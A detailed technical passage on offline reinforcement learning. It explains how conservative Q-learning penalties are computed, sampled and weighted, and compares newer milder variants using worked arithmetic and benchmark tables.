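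Their online regret bound also depends on the baseline. It grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest ratio, over all answers, of the calibration model's probability to the reference model's. If both are the same model, $\kappa = 1$. If the calibration model is a uniform policy that gives some answer 10,000 times the probability that the reference model does, the bound is at least 100 times looser, and for long answers the ratio could be far larger. Performance might not suffer as much, since this is only an upper bound, but the bound gives no reason to choose a uniform policy.

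VPO outperformed plain maximum likelihood over the long run in simulated choice problems, although its regret was slightly higher during the first 100 rounds. Those tests used the same policy as the reference, behaviour and calibration policy, so the results support the regulariser but don't show how the choice of baseline matters. Cen and colleagues interpret three methods published at about the same time as different choices of calibration policy, so these choices could be compared directly.

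### A rule for choosing

The baseline should be the policy that a conservative method can safely fall back on, or the one that an optimistic method should move away from. For a fixed dataset, this means subtracting the average Q-value of the actions in the data. Subtracting nothing makes sense when every Q-value has to be a lower bound, though it makes the values much lower. A uniform baseline is safe offline only if the data is close to uniformly random.

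Subtracting the data is also the natural first choice for encouraging an online agent to try unfamiliar actions. It removes the common drift without singling out rare actions, and its effect fades as the agent collects evidence. Subtracting nothing is reasonable if the drift is small or if a learned model ties values to observed rewards. Subtracting a uniform random policy may help keep an actor from changing its policy too often, which was Liu and colleagues' aim, but it needs a separate source of exploration and an ablation against the other two options.

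You can check someone else's regulariser by working out the sign of $\alpha(p(a) - q(a))$ for an action that is missing from the data. The term lowers the action's value if the sign is positive and raises it if the sign is negative. Suppose there are ten actions and the policy takes the missing one 5 per cent of the time. With a uniform baseline, a conservative penalty then has the sign of $0.05 - 0.10$, which is negative, so it raises the action's value when it should lower it.

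## Using random actions to compute the penalty

Code for CQL usually samples uniformly random actions, even though CQL's baseline is the data. The uniform policy can instead be the prior, the distribution that the log-sum-exp penalty reweights towards actions with high Q-values. It can also be a proposal, from which the code samples actions to estimate a quantity it cannot compute exactly. Changing the prior changes the penalty itself, whereas changing the proposal should only affect the accuracy of the estimate.

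### Prior and proposal

With a short list of actions, Kumar and colleagues compute the log-sum-exp exactly. With continuous actions, they use importance sampling to estimate the integral that replaces the sum. For any proposal density $g$ that is positive everywhere,

$$\int e^{Q(s,a)}\, da = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim g}\Big[\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{g(a)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim g}\big[e^{Q(s,a) - \ln g(a)}\big].$$

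Dividing by $g(a)$ compensates for drawing some actions more often than others, so the expected result does not depend on $g$.

With a prior $\rho$, the penalty contains $\ln \int \rho(a) e^{Q(s,a)} da$. If $\rho$ is uniform, this differs from the plain log-sum-exp only by a constant. If the actions are sampled from $\rho$, the prior and sampling densities cancel, so the term becomes $\ln \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \rho}[e^{Q(s,a)}]$ and needs no importance weights.

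Code that leaves out the densities therefore computes a different penalty, whose prior is the mixture of distributions that supplied the samples. *Code for Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* has an optional setting for this, CQL(ρ), which its instructions describe as CQL without the importance sampling.

### The procedure

For each state $s$ in a batch, with recorded action $a$ and next state $s'$:

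1. Draw $N$ actions uniformly from the allowed range.
2. Draw $N$ actions from the current policy at $s$ and another $N$ from the policy at $s'$, and keep their log-densities.
3. Evaluate all $3N$ actions at $s$, including those drawn at $s'$.
4. Subtract from each Q-value the log-density of the distribution that produced the action.
5. Take the log-sum-exp of the results and subtract $\ln 3N$, which turns the sum into an average.
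6. Subtract $Q(s,a)$ and average over the batch.

In pseudocode, for $d$ action dimensions that each run from −1 to 1:

```
u      = uniform(-1, 1, shape=[B, N, d])
p, lp  = policy.sample(s, N)         # actions, log-densities
n, ln  = policy.sample(s_next, N)
p, lp, n, ln = stop_gradient(p, lp, n, ln)

x = concat(Q(s, u) + d*log(2),       # log-density is -d*log(2)
           Q(s, p) - lp,
           Q(s, n) - ln)             # shape [B, 3N]

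penalty = mean(logsumexp(x, axis=1) - log(3*N) - Q(s, a))
loss    = bellman_error + alpha * penalty
```

The formula in Kumar and colleagues' paper uses only ten uniform random actions and ten actions from the policy at $s$. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Kang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes the version with three sources, which adds actions from the policy at the next state, $s'$. Consecutive states tend to be similar, so these actions are often plausible at $s$ too.

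Leaving out $\ln 3N$ does not change any gradient, but it raises the reported penalty by 3.4 when $N = 10$, which matters if the code compares the penalty with a threshold. In an actor-critic with two Q-networks, each network needs its own penalty.

### Six action dimensions

If a robot's actions have six dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1, the action space has volume $2^6 = 64$. The uniform density is therefore 1/64, and its logarithm is −4.16. Step 4 subtracts this logarithm, which adds 4.16 to the Q-value of every uniform sample.

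Uniform samples seldom land near any particular action. The chance of landing within 0.1 of a given interior point is 1/10 in one dimension and $10^{-6}$ in six. Suppose training takes a million steps, with 256 states per step and ten uniform draws per state, on a dataset of a million transitions. Each recorded state receives about 2,560 uniform draws, so in six dimensions only about one state in 390 gets a draw that close to the action the policy would select.

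The procedure also needs policy samples because uniform draws can miss a narrow peak in Q. Let Q be 20 within 0.1 of the actor's preferred action in every dimension, and 0 everywhere else. The exact log-sum-exp is 10.35, but the estimate from ten uniform draws is almost always 4.16 because they all miss the peak. Adding ten policy samples spread evenly over the peak typically raises the estimate to 9.65. Each policy sample has a log-density of 9.66, so it enters the log-sum-exp as 20 − 9.66 = 10.34. Together, the policy samples receive 99.8 per cent of the downward force, the same share as in the exact calculation.

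If the peak in the same example is only 10 high, the exact penalty puts about 2 per cent of its force there, because the peak fills a millionth of the range. The peak has to rise to $6 \ln 10 = 13.8$ above its surroundings before it receives half the force. In 24 dimensions, a peak of the same width would have to rise to 55. Real Q-networks are smoother than this, but a uniform prior still tends to penalise narrow peaks only weakly, even with accurate sampling.

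### Why the estimate gets noisier with more dimensions

The sampling problem remains even when Q is smooth. If Q rises linearly by 2 across each action dimension, the variance of $e^Q$ under uniform sampling, divided by the square of its mean, is 4.1 in six dimensions and 689 in 24. Matching the relative precision of ten samples in six dimensions would take about 1,670 samples in 24.

Policy samples also add noise. An action drawn from a Gaussian policy is weighted in inverse proportion to its density, which falls steeply away from the mean. Ignoring the effects of Q and of keeping actions in range, the logarithm of this weight has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions. That is 1.7 in six dimensions and 3.5 in 24. An action whose log weight is one standard deviation above average therefore counts about 6 times as much as an average one in six dimensions,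 and about 32 times as much in 24. A single unusual action can then receive most of the downward push on Q-values, even if its own Q-value is ordinary.

The noise also biases the log-sum-exp estimate downward, because the logarithm of a noisy average is lower on average than the logarithm of the true mean. Drawing more samples reduces both the noise and the bias, but it requires $3N$ extra evaluations per state for each Q-network, or 30 for $N = 10$ and 150 for $N = 50$.

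### Linear, soft-max or the previous policy

The samples can enter the penalty in three ways:

| Form | What the code computes | Densities needed? | Where the downward force goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | average Q over samples from the penalised policy | no | equally to every sample |
| Soft-max with a uniform prior, CQL(H) | log-sum-exp of Q minus log-density | yes | to samples with a high Q-value and a low density |
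| Soft-max with the previous policy as prior, CQL(ρ) | log-sum-exp of Q over samples from that policy | no | to the highest-valued actions the policy already takes |

The linear form is the least noisy, but it pushes an action's value down no less strongly as that value falls. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on robot manipulation, reports trouble with a weighted version of it. The paper's method, TIGER, multiplies the Q-values of sampled actions by a weight between 0 and 1, so that an action is penalised less if it would move the robot's hand towards a pose that an imitation policy predicts.

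The critic saturated within about 15 epochs of pretraining on simulated tasks with the linear form. It needed a floor under the values of unseen actions to stabilise, but the floor made the value estimates oscillate again. The soft-max form needed no floor, and adding one destabilised learning.

This favours the soft-max, though less clearly for plain CQL than for TIGER. The weights apply to the sampled actions but not to the data action, so adding a constant to every Q-value now changes the penalty. If the average weight is 0.8, raising every Q-value by 1 lowers the linear penalty by 0.2, so minimising the penalty pushes all the Q-values up. The soft-max has the same flaw, but it is milder if the values are positive and similar, because high-weight actions then dominate. A comparison without the weights would show how much of the problem comes from linearity.

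For the two soft-max forms, Kumar and colleagues' D4RL results, averaged here by group, depend strongly on the task:

| Tasks | CQL(H), uniform prior | CQL(ρ), previous policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in two small mazes | 79.0 | 67.3 |
| Ant in four larger mazes | 36.4 | 3.8 |
| Kitchen, three datasets | 48.2 | 44.6 |
| Robot hand, pen, human data | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| Robot hand, seven other datasets | 8.0 | 8.7 |

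They attribute CQL(ρ)'s higher scores and steadier training on the robot hand to the hand's 24 dimensions, which make the importance weights noisy. This explanation fits the arithmetic above, but nearly all of the advantage in scores comes from one dataset, and the averages cover only four seeds.

On three locomotion datasets, returns were 51 to 81 per cent higher with CQL(H) than with CQL(ρ). This is probably because CQL(ρ) samples only actions the policy already takes, so it may not lower the value of an overestimated action until the policy has moved towards it. The uniform prior is the better default for robots with few joints, but the previous policy is worth trying as the prior when the penalty varies widely from batch to batch.

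### How many samples to draw

Kang and colleagues tested 10, 30 and 50 actions from each of the three sources as part of a wider study of implementation choices. Their best version, CQL+, uses 50 from each, a lower learning rate for the policy and a different activation function. It scored a total of 731.9 on D4RL's locomotion tasks, against 698.5 for the original implementation. They say the number of samples contributed significantly, but the 5 per cent gain comes from all three changes together. They also chose the settings on the same tasks they report, with three seeds.

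Later practice has not clearly followed them. CORL, a library of offline algorithms, still draws ten actions by default, as does the CQL configuration in Ray, a framework for large-scale training. A replication that changed only the number of samples, preferably on a robot with many joints, would be more useful than another sweep that varies several settings at once. Until then, ten is a reasonable starting point, and a run with 50 is an easy way to check whether sampling noise is causing trouble.

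The type of policy made a larger difference. CQL normally uses a tanh-squashed Gaussian, which samples from a Gaussian and applies tanh to keep the result between −1 and 1. When Kang and colleagues instead applied tanh only to the mean and clipped the samples to that range, performance fell by 17 per cent, the largest loss in their CQL ablation.

One possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is an error in the importance sampling. If a Gaussian has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.1, clipping moves 31 per cent of its draws to exactly 1. If all six action dimensions are like this, 89 per cent of actions contain at least one clipped value, and the Gaussian density gives those actions the wrong weight.

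Normalising the rewards also reduced CQL's performance by nearly 9 per cent. Rescaling them changes the Q-values but not the log-densities, so it changes which samples contribute most to the log-sum-exp.

### Penalising only values above a quantile

The log-sum-exp penalty lowers a random action's value even if that value is already low. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) avoid most of this by comparing the values of sampled actions with returns the behaviour policy might earn.

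Their algorithm, YOEO, first learns the distribution of the behaviour policy's returns from each state. Let $Y_{0.1}(s)$ be the return that it falls below one time in ten, and $Y_{0.9}(s)$ the return that it falls below nine times in ten. YOEO then trains a Q-network towards the reward plus the discounted median return from the next state, with the penalty

$$\ln\Big[e^{Y_{0.9}(s)} + \sum_{a \sim \pi} e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] + \ln\Big[e^{Y_{0.1}(s)} + \sum_{b \sim u} e^{Q(s,b)}\Big].$$

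The quantiles are constants here, so the penalty can lower only the Q-values. For a single random action and $Y_{0.1} = 10$, the downward force is 0.99 at a Q-value of 15, 0.5 at 10 and 0.007 at 5. The limit is lower for random actions than for the policy's actions because Goo and Niekum expect a random policy to do badly. The penalty sums over the samples instead of averaging them, so drawing more samples strengthens it.

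Their ablation shows how much the uniform samples contribute:

| Dataset | Policy samples only | Policy and uniform samples |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 49.1 | 42.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 21.2 | 41.9 |
| Hopper medium | 14.9 | 71.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 29.0 | 74.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 58.2 | 112.1 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.3 | 89.5 |

When a single policy collected the data, the state almost determines the action, so a Q-network can fit the data while ignoring its action input. Computing the penalty with random actions forces the network to distinguish recorded actions from others. The sampled actions don't need to be close to the actor's choice for this to work, so uniform samples can be useful even where they estimate an integral over actions poorly.

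Goo and Niekum suspect that the random draws give their penalty a high variance, and they take the minimum over five Q-networks. Averaged over the same six datasets, their method scored 52 with one network and 72 with five, although taking the minimum also adds pessimism.

The penalty's random samples can also miss overrated actions, and the trained actor presumably found some of these on two of the three kitchen datasets. It scored 17 and 6, while a policy that used the same Q-values but was restricted to recorded actions from similar states scored 47 and 40. YOEO also evaluates only the behaviour policy, which makes it more stable but loses the repeated improvement that Q-learning offers.

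### Regressing unseen actions to the lowest return

*Q-Transformer* computes the penalty without sampling actions. Its robot has eight action dimensions, each divided into 256 bins, which gives about $10^{19}$ possible actions. But the network selects a bin for one dimension at a time, given the bins already selected, so the penalty only has to cover the 255 bins other than the recorded one in each dimension, or 2,040 per time step.

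The penalty also has a different shape. For each dimension, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2 \cdot 255} \sum_{b \ne a} \big(Q(s,b) - 0\big)^2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded bin. Rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, so 0 is the lowest possible return. CQL's penalty has no minimum for an unseen action, but this one does, at exactly 0.

For a table of Q-values, the solution multiplies each target by

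$$\frac{\beta(a)}{\beta(a) + \alpha\,(1 - \beta(a))/255}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a bin that makes up 1 per cent of the data keeps 72 per cent of its target value, and one that makes up 0.1 per cent keeps 20 per cent. A rare action can still have a lower value than a common one, but never lower than the minimum possible in the task.

In a simulated picking task, about 8 per cent of the data were human demonstrations and the rest were noisy replays of them. Replacing this penalty with the soft-max one reduced the success rate to about 8 per cent, and removing the penalty made performance collapse. According to the paper, the soft-max penalty also raises the values of recorded actions, including those that led to failure, which pulls the policy towards imitating the whole dataset.

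The scale of the Q-values may have contributed. *Q-Transformer* keeps them between 0 and 1. If the ablation kept that restriction, the softmax could never give the recorded bin a probability above $e/(e + 255)$, or about 1 per cent. The penalty would then keep pushing up the Q-values of recorded actions at nearly full strength, however good or bad the actions were. Dividing the Q-values by a small temperature would have made the comparison fairer to CQL.

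Regression to the lowest return suits tasks that end in success or failure, but it is less suitable when that return is extreme. If an agent can lose 1 point on each of 1,000 steps, unseen actions get a target of −1,000, and the squared error becomes large enough to distort the values of similar recorded actions. The number of network outputs also grows with the number of joints, which the paper lists as a limitation for humanoid robots.

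### Errors that do not crash the program

An agent often still trains when its penalty is coded incorrectly, so it is worth testing the code before a long run. The examples below use actions with six dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The code leaves out the log-densities | With Q set to 0 and uniform samples only, the averaged log-sum-exp is 0 instead of 4.16 |
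| It adds them instead of subtracting | The same test gives −4.16 |
| The policy's log-density ignores the tanh function | In one dimension, the density does not integrate to 1. For an action at 0.99 in all six dimensions, Q minus log-density is too high by 23.5 |
| The uniform draws cover the wrong range | If the motors accept only −0.4 to 0.4, one draw in 244 is a legal action, so the penalty mostly lowers values that no policy can use |
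| States and samples pair up wrongly, or the log-sum-exp runs over the batch | With every sample replaced by the data action and every log-density by 0, the penalty is not exactly 0 |
| The temperature also divides the log-densities | With Q set to 0, the uniform estimate stays at 4.16 instead of scaling with the temperature |
| The penalty's gradient reaches the actor | The actor has non-zero gradients straight after the critic's backward pass |
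| The code sums the penalty over the batch but averages the Bellman error | Doubling the batch size doubles the penalty's share of the loss |

Some failures are unrelated to the penalty. The slides of *neurips deeprl implementation talk* recommend first running SARSA, a method whose target uses the next action in the data instead of the policy's choice. SARSA never uses the value of an unrecorded action, so if it fails too, the cause is probably something basic, such as the discount factor, the network size or the update rate of the target network. If SARSA works and CQL does not, the next things to check are the sampling code and the penalty weight.

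## Setting the strength of the penalty

A correctly coded penalty can still produce a poor policy if its weight, α, is wrong. If α is too small, unseen actions stay overrated, and if it is too large, the policy copies the data. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, argue that no single weight avoids both problems, because the best value depends on the task, the stage of training, and how much data there is for each state.

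### α as a price per step

When Q-values are stored in a table, the two-term penalty in effect subtracts $\alpha D(s)$ from the reward at each step, where $D(s)$ is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the data at state $s$. So α has the same units as reward.

An expert on Hopper receives a reward of about 3.2 per step. With α = 5, even a policy that raises the reward from 0 to 3.2 offsets the penalty only if $D$ is below about 0.65. If the policy and the data are both Gaussian with the same spread, the policy's average action can then differ from the data's by up to 0.7 standard deviations. This figure is only a guide, because a network shares values between similar actions and never minimises the loss exactly, but 5 does not seem to be a small weight on this task.

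The weight α also has to scale with the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the Q-values and the linear penalty by 10 but the squared Bellman error by 100, so α must be ten times as large to keep the same balance. The log-sum-exp penalty also needs a temperature ten times as high, because otherwise the softmax becomes sharper. Dividing the rewards by 10 and leaving α at 5 is in effect the same as using an α of 50 with the original rewards.

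### What the theorem asks for

The CQL theorem requires α to be at least the largest likely sampling error in any recorded state, divided by the smallest $D(s)$. More data lowers this threshold, and larger rewards raise it.

Suppose rewards are at most 1, the discount is 0.99 and the constant $C$ in the error term is 1. The error at a state with 100 recorded visits could then be as large as 10. With $D = 1.78$, as in the earlier two-action example, α must be at least 5.6. Four times as many visits would halve this minimum to 2.8.

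Kumar and colleagues' settings for Atari games fit this pattern. They used α = 1 with 10 per cent of the data and α = 4 with 1 per cent. Under the square-root rule, a tenfold reduction in data would raise α by a factor of 3.2, which is close to the fourfold increase they used.

However, nobody can calculate the threshold for a real task. The constant is unknown, and the formula combines the worst error with the smallest divergence even if they occur in different states. With function approximation, the penalty must also offset the errors of a network that cannot represent the true values. The threshold also only rules out overestimation of the policy's value and doesn't determine which α gives the best policy.

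### Fixed weights and target gaps

Kim and Oh describe 5 and 10 as the typical choices of α for CQL. Kumar and colleagues used 5 for the D4RL locomotion tasks, where it gave stable Q-values. For the harder tasks they adjusted α during training, with a target $\tau$ for the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average value of the recorded actions:

$$\min_Q \max_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] - \tau\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

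After each critic update, the code raises the penalty weight α if the gap is wider than the target $\tau$ and lowers it, but never below zero, if the gap is narrower. This version did far better than a fixed α on the ant mazes.

The user now has to choose $\tau$, and the choice matters a great deal. Kumar and colleagues tried three values:

| Target gap τ | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | α sometimes rose into the millions, and Q-values sometimes fell to about −1,000,000 |
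| 5 | Q-values were lower bounds on the kitchen and robot-hand tasks |
| 10 | on several datasets with human demonstrations, Q-values diverged above 1,000,000 |

A low target may cause trouble partly because the gap cannot always get that small. The gap equals the imitation loss of the softmax policy on the data, and no policy can get that loss below the entropy of β. If ten actions are equally common, the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.3$, so a target of 2 cannot be met and α keeps rising throughout training. For uniformly random data in six action dimensions from −1 to 1, the minimum is 4.16. Data from a single expert has a much lower minimum, so this cannot fully explain Kumar and colleagues' runs.

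Targets do not transfer well between codebases either. Kim and Oh use 0.8 for the ant mazes, well below the value that caused the runaway above. Code that leaves out the constant $\ln 3N$ needs a higher target. The gap is a difference between Q-values, so the right target also depends on the reward scale, as α does.

### Reading the Q-values

We can recognise some Q-values as too high without running the policy. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so any Q-value above 100 must be wrong. In a task whose only reward is 1, given once at success, the limit is 1.

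Kumar and colleagues also track how the best of several random actions compares with the recorded one:

$$\hat\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{i \le N} Q(s,a_i) - Q(s,a)\Big], \qquad a_1,\dots,a_N \sim u.$$

They plotted this quantity for CQL and BEAR on two Hopper datasets. With expert data, BEAR's $\hat\Delta$ was positive and kept rising, and its return eventually deteriorated. With medium data, BEAR's $\hat\Delta$ was smaller but still positive, and its return fluctuated without falling suddenly. CQL's $\hat\Delta$ was generally negative on both datasets, and its return did not deteriorate on the expert data.

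Even a perfect critic can give a positive $\hat\Delta$. If the true values of a state's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the data is uniformly random, the recorded action is worth 0.5 on average and the best of ten random actions 0.91, a difference of +0.41. A positive value is much more alarming on expert data, where random actions should be worse than the recorded ones. A negative value can be falsely reassuring, because the random draws may miss a narrow peak in the critic's values that the actor has found, so the same difference should also be computed with the actor's own actions.

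Too strong a penalty leaves different traces:

| Measurement | Penalty too weak | Penalty too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values of recorded actions | above the highest possible return | below the lowest possible return and still falling |
| Best random action minus recorded action | positive and rising, on good data | ever more negative |
| The actor's choices in recorded states | far from any recorded action | as close to the data as those of a plain imitator |
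| α, if adjusted automatically | near zero while Q-values climb | rising without levelling off |

An actor that resembles the data may still be good, because the data may already be close to optimal. A stricter test is to retrain with every reward set to zero. If the actor hardly changes, the rewards had little influence on it. Very low values also cause trouble when training continues online, a problem that calibrated Q-learning addresses.

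### Tuning without trying the policy

Kumar and colleagues say they chose $\alpha$ and $\tau$ from the trends in the Q-values and the size of the penalty, without running policies in the environment. This can rule out settings that have clearly failed, but ranking the rest is much harder.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains a controller to hold buses at stops so that they stay evenly spaced, ranks policies by the critic's average value in the last round of training. This is a poor way to choose α, though it may work for settings such as network size, because the penalty itself lowers the average by up to $\alpha D/(1-\gamma)$. If $D$ stays at 1 and the discount is 0.99, raising α from 1 to 5 can lower the predicted value by 400, whether or not the policy gets worse. The criterion therefore favours weak penalties, and a critic whose values had diverged upwards would rank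 first.

*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) uses a criterion with nearly the opposite bias. It compares the predicted value at the start of an episode with the discounted returns in the dataset, and scores each run at the step where the squared error is smallest. This comparison exposes gross overestimation, and it showed that one older Q-learning method was very unstable across settings. But the recorded returns come from the behaviour policy, so using this criterion to choose α favours imitation. If the behaviour policy earns 50 and a new policy would earn 80, an accurate critic of the new policy has a squared error of 900, while an accurate critic of a policy that copies the data has an error of zero.

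No offline statistic can solve the problem completely. Suppose two environments match on every recorded transition and differ only in one unseen action, which earns 100 in the first and loses 100 in the second. Their datasets are identical, so every offline check gives the same result for both, yet a weak penalty could be right in the first and disastrous in the second. Offline tuning therefore always relies on an assumption about unseen actions, such as that similar actions have similar values.

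The length of training also needs tuning, which Kumar and colleagues call an open problem because there is no good validation measure. CQL finished learning on many Hopper and Walker2d datasets after about 500,000 updates, but it was still improving on HalfCheetah after a million. On one HalfCheetah dataset, longer training raised the return from about 7,000 to 9,000.

A reasonable procedure is to train with several penalty weights spaced about a factor of three apart, discard the runs that produce impossible Q-values, and use any available real trials to test the rest. If no trials are possible and the policy that generated the data was acceptable, the largest remaining weight is the safest choice, because overrating an action can do far more harm than missing an improvement by imitating the data too closely.

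### Giving unseen actions a ceiling

Several newer methods change the penalty so that less depends on its weight. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the downward push with a target. In its theoretical version, MCQ gives every unsupported action the value

$$\max_{a' :\, \beta(a'|s) > 0} Q(s,a') - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. An unseen action may be overrated, but never by enough to beat the best supported one.

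The practical algorithm cannot search the whole support of β, so it trains a generative model to imitate the data. It draws ten actions from the model, takes the highest of their Q-values as the target $y'$, and minimises

$$w\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big] + (1-w)\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\big[(Q(s,a) - y')^2\big].$$

Unlike CQL's penalty, the second term has a minimum, and it also raises action values that are too low. The practical version drops $\delta$ because the best of ten draws usually falls a little short of the true maximum. Because the margin is narrow, the actor is only weakly discouraged from choosing an unseen action rated almost as high as the best supported one, and a small network error can reverse their order.

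With a table, the paper proves that the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. It presents this as a tighter guarantee than CQL's, but CQL's bound subtracts an allowance for sampling error and this one assumes exact updates. A second result covers an imperfect imitation model. If the model differs from β by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, and rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, the target exceeds the best supported value by no more than

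$$\big(1 - (1-2\epsilon)^N\big)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, ten draws and a discount of 0.99, that is still 18 times the maximum reward.

On 15 locomotion datasets, MCQ had an average score of 79.2 over four seeds, against 67.3 for CQL. The gap was wider on the three random datasets (25.8 against 10.2) than on the three expert ones (104.9 against 100.4). The weight $w$ still needs tuning. Values from 0.7 to just below 1 generally worked, but the Q-values collapsed at 0.5 and 0.3.

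### Sparing actions close to the data

A network may estimate an unseen action quite well if the data contains similar ones. Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, therefore penalise only distant actions. Their method, SCQ, treats an action as out of distribution if it lies at least $\delta$ away from every action recorded in that state. Let $\pi_{\text{far}}$ be the current policy restricted to such actions. The loss is

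$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi_{\text{far}}}[Q(s,a)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

This is CQL's one-term penalty on a smaller set of actions, so distant actions still have no floor.

Because continuous states rarely recur, the code measures distance by a generative model's error in reconstructing each action. It sets the threshold $\delta$ to the average error on the dataset, so any recorded action with an above-average error counts as out of distribution. Shimizu and colleagues list misclassification as a limitation.

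*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (SCQ) proves two results for linear problems. The first is that, with a suitable α, no Q-value exceeds its true value by more than $\varepsilon$. This result assumes that the network interpolates well, with errors of at most $\varepsilon$ near the data. The second is that for any CQL weight there is an SCQ weight that gives a lower bound at least as tight. The proof requires the policy to take some distant actions in every state, and the theorem gives no method for finding the weight.

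SCQ averaged 80.3 on the 15 locomotion datasets, against 70.4 for CQL, and 79.2 against 50.6 on six ant mazes, with ten seeds. But for the mazes, Shimizu and colleagues also add an imitation term to the actor, and their ablation suggests that the penalty contributes little there:

| Tasks | SCQ | SCQ with α = 0 | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium, medium-replay and medium-expert | 74.8 | 34.1 | 61.9 |
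| Ant in four larger mazes | 71.9 | 64.8 | 36.4 |

Without the penalty, SCQ keeps about four fifths of its lead over CQL in the larger mazes, but on HalfCheetah the penalty is essential. Shimizu and colleagues also say that the method needs extensive tuning for each environment.

### A different weight in each state

Luo and colleagues keep CQL's log-sum-exp penalty but train a second network to output a weight α(s) for each state. They adjust it by minimising

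$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\big(\ln \pi(a|s) - C_n(s)\big)\,\alpha(s)\big],$$

where $C_n(s)$ is the policy's log-density $n$ standard deviations from its mean. For a Gaussian policy in one dimension, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the inner bracket is

$$\frac{n^2\sigma^2 - (a-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The weight therefore falls if the recorded action lies within $n$ standard deviations of the policy's mean and rises otherwise. The method starts with a small $n$ to keep the policy near the data, then steadily increases $n$. It stops adjusting the weights once the log-densities of the recorded actions exceed their thresholds on average.

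Applying the penalty to all the data would tie the policy to bad recorded actions as well as good ones, so Luo and colleagues apply it only to selected data. If the trajectories are of similar quality, they select those with high returns. If quality varies widely, they first estimate values using only recorded actions, then select the actions that are better than average for their state. Selecting whole trajectories from mixed data left many states without a constraint, which made performance worse and less stable.

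The paper's one proposition is that the CQL(H) penalty equals an imitation loss for a softmax policy, which is the identity derived earlier from *SQIL*. This justifies using the policy's log-densities to set the penalty's weight, but it does not guarantee a lower bound or an improvement.

Over four seeds, the total score on 12 locomotion datasets rose from 1,030.4 with plain CQL to 1,139.1 with this method, and the 95 per cent intervals do not overlap. On six ant mazes, the total rose from 294.1 to 406.8, with overlapping intervals. The largest gain was on a small maze with varied starts and goals, where the score rose from 27.8 to 80.2. The method replaces α with several other settings, including the first and last values of $n$ and the cut-off for a high return.

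### Using more of each recorded trajectory

Kim and Oh leave the penalty alone and change the Bellman target, so that the critic relies less on actions that nobody took. Their method, CPQL, takes five consecutive recorded steps and works backwards:

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{i+1}, \pi(s_{i+1})) + \lambda\, G_{i+1}\big].$$

$G_0$ then replaces $y$. At $\lambda = 0$, $G_0$ is the usual one-step target, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to what actually happened next.

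With $\lambda = 0.9$, five steps and a discount of 0.99, the weights on the actor's Q-values sum to 0.96 instead of 0.99. An error repeated in every state then compounds to about 25 times its size instead of 100, so the overestimate of 82 in the earlier ten-action example would be about 20, leaving less for the penalty to correct.

The new theorem concerns the $\lambda$-weighted mixture of β and the learned policy $\pi$. Apart from sampling error, its return exceeds the data's by at least

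$$\frac{\alpha(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}[D(s)],$$

averaged over the states that the mixture visits. The guarantee does not cover $\pi$ on its own. The theory also fails to explain why a small α is enough in practice. Compared with $\lambda = 0$, the weight that guarantees a lower bound grows by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma\lambda)(1-\lambda))$, which is 92 at $\lambda = 0.9$. The slower compounding of errors is a more plausible reason.

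Averaged over five seeds, CPQL scored a total of 1,252.1 on the 15 locomotion datasets and 397.6 on the six ant mazes, while CQL scored 1,010.2 and 303.6. Kim and Oh also varied α for both methods on Walker2d, where CPQL performed better and was less sensitive to α. They warn that long returns can hurt performance when the recorded behaviour is poor, and that a small $\lambda$ is preferable then.

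### How far to trust the milder methods

All four methods beat CQL in their own papers, shown here as average scores per dataset:

| Method | Locomotion datasets | Method | CQL | Method, ant mazes | CQL, ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ | 15 | 79.2 | 67.3 | – | – |
| SCQ | 15 | 80.3 | 70.4 | 79.2 | 50.6 |
| State-adaptive CQL | 12, none random | 94.9 | 85.9 | 67.8 | 49.0 |
| CPQL | 15 | 83.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 50.6 |

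The results in the table are less reliable than they look. When Shimizu and colleagues ran MCQ's official code with ten seeds, the gain of about 10 points disappeared. MCQ averaged 70.0 on the locomotion tasks, slightly below CQL's 70.4. It scored 0 on most of the ant maze tasks, even after they tuned it, while Kim and Oh list an average of 46.4 for MCQ, taken from another paper.

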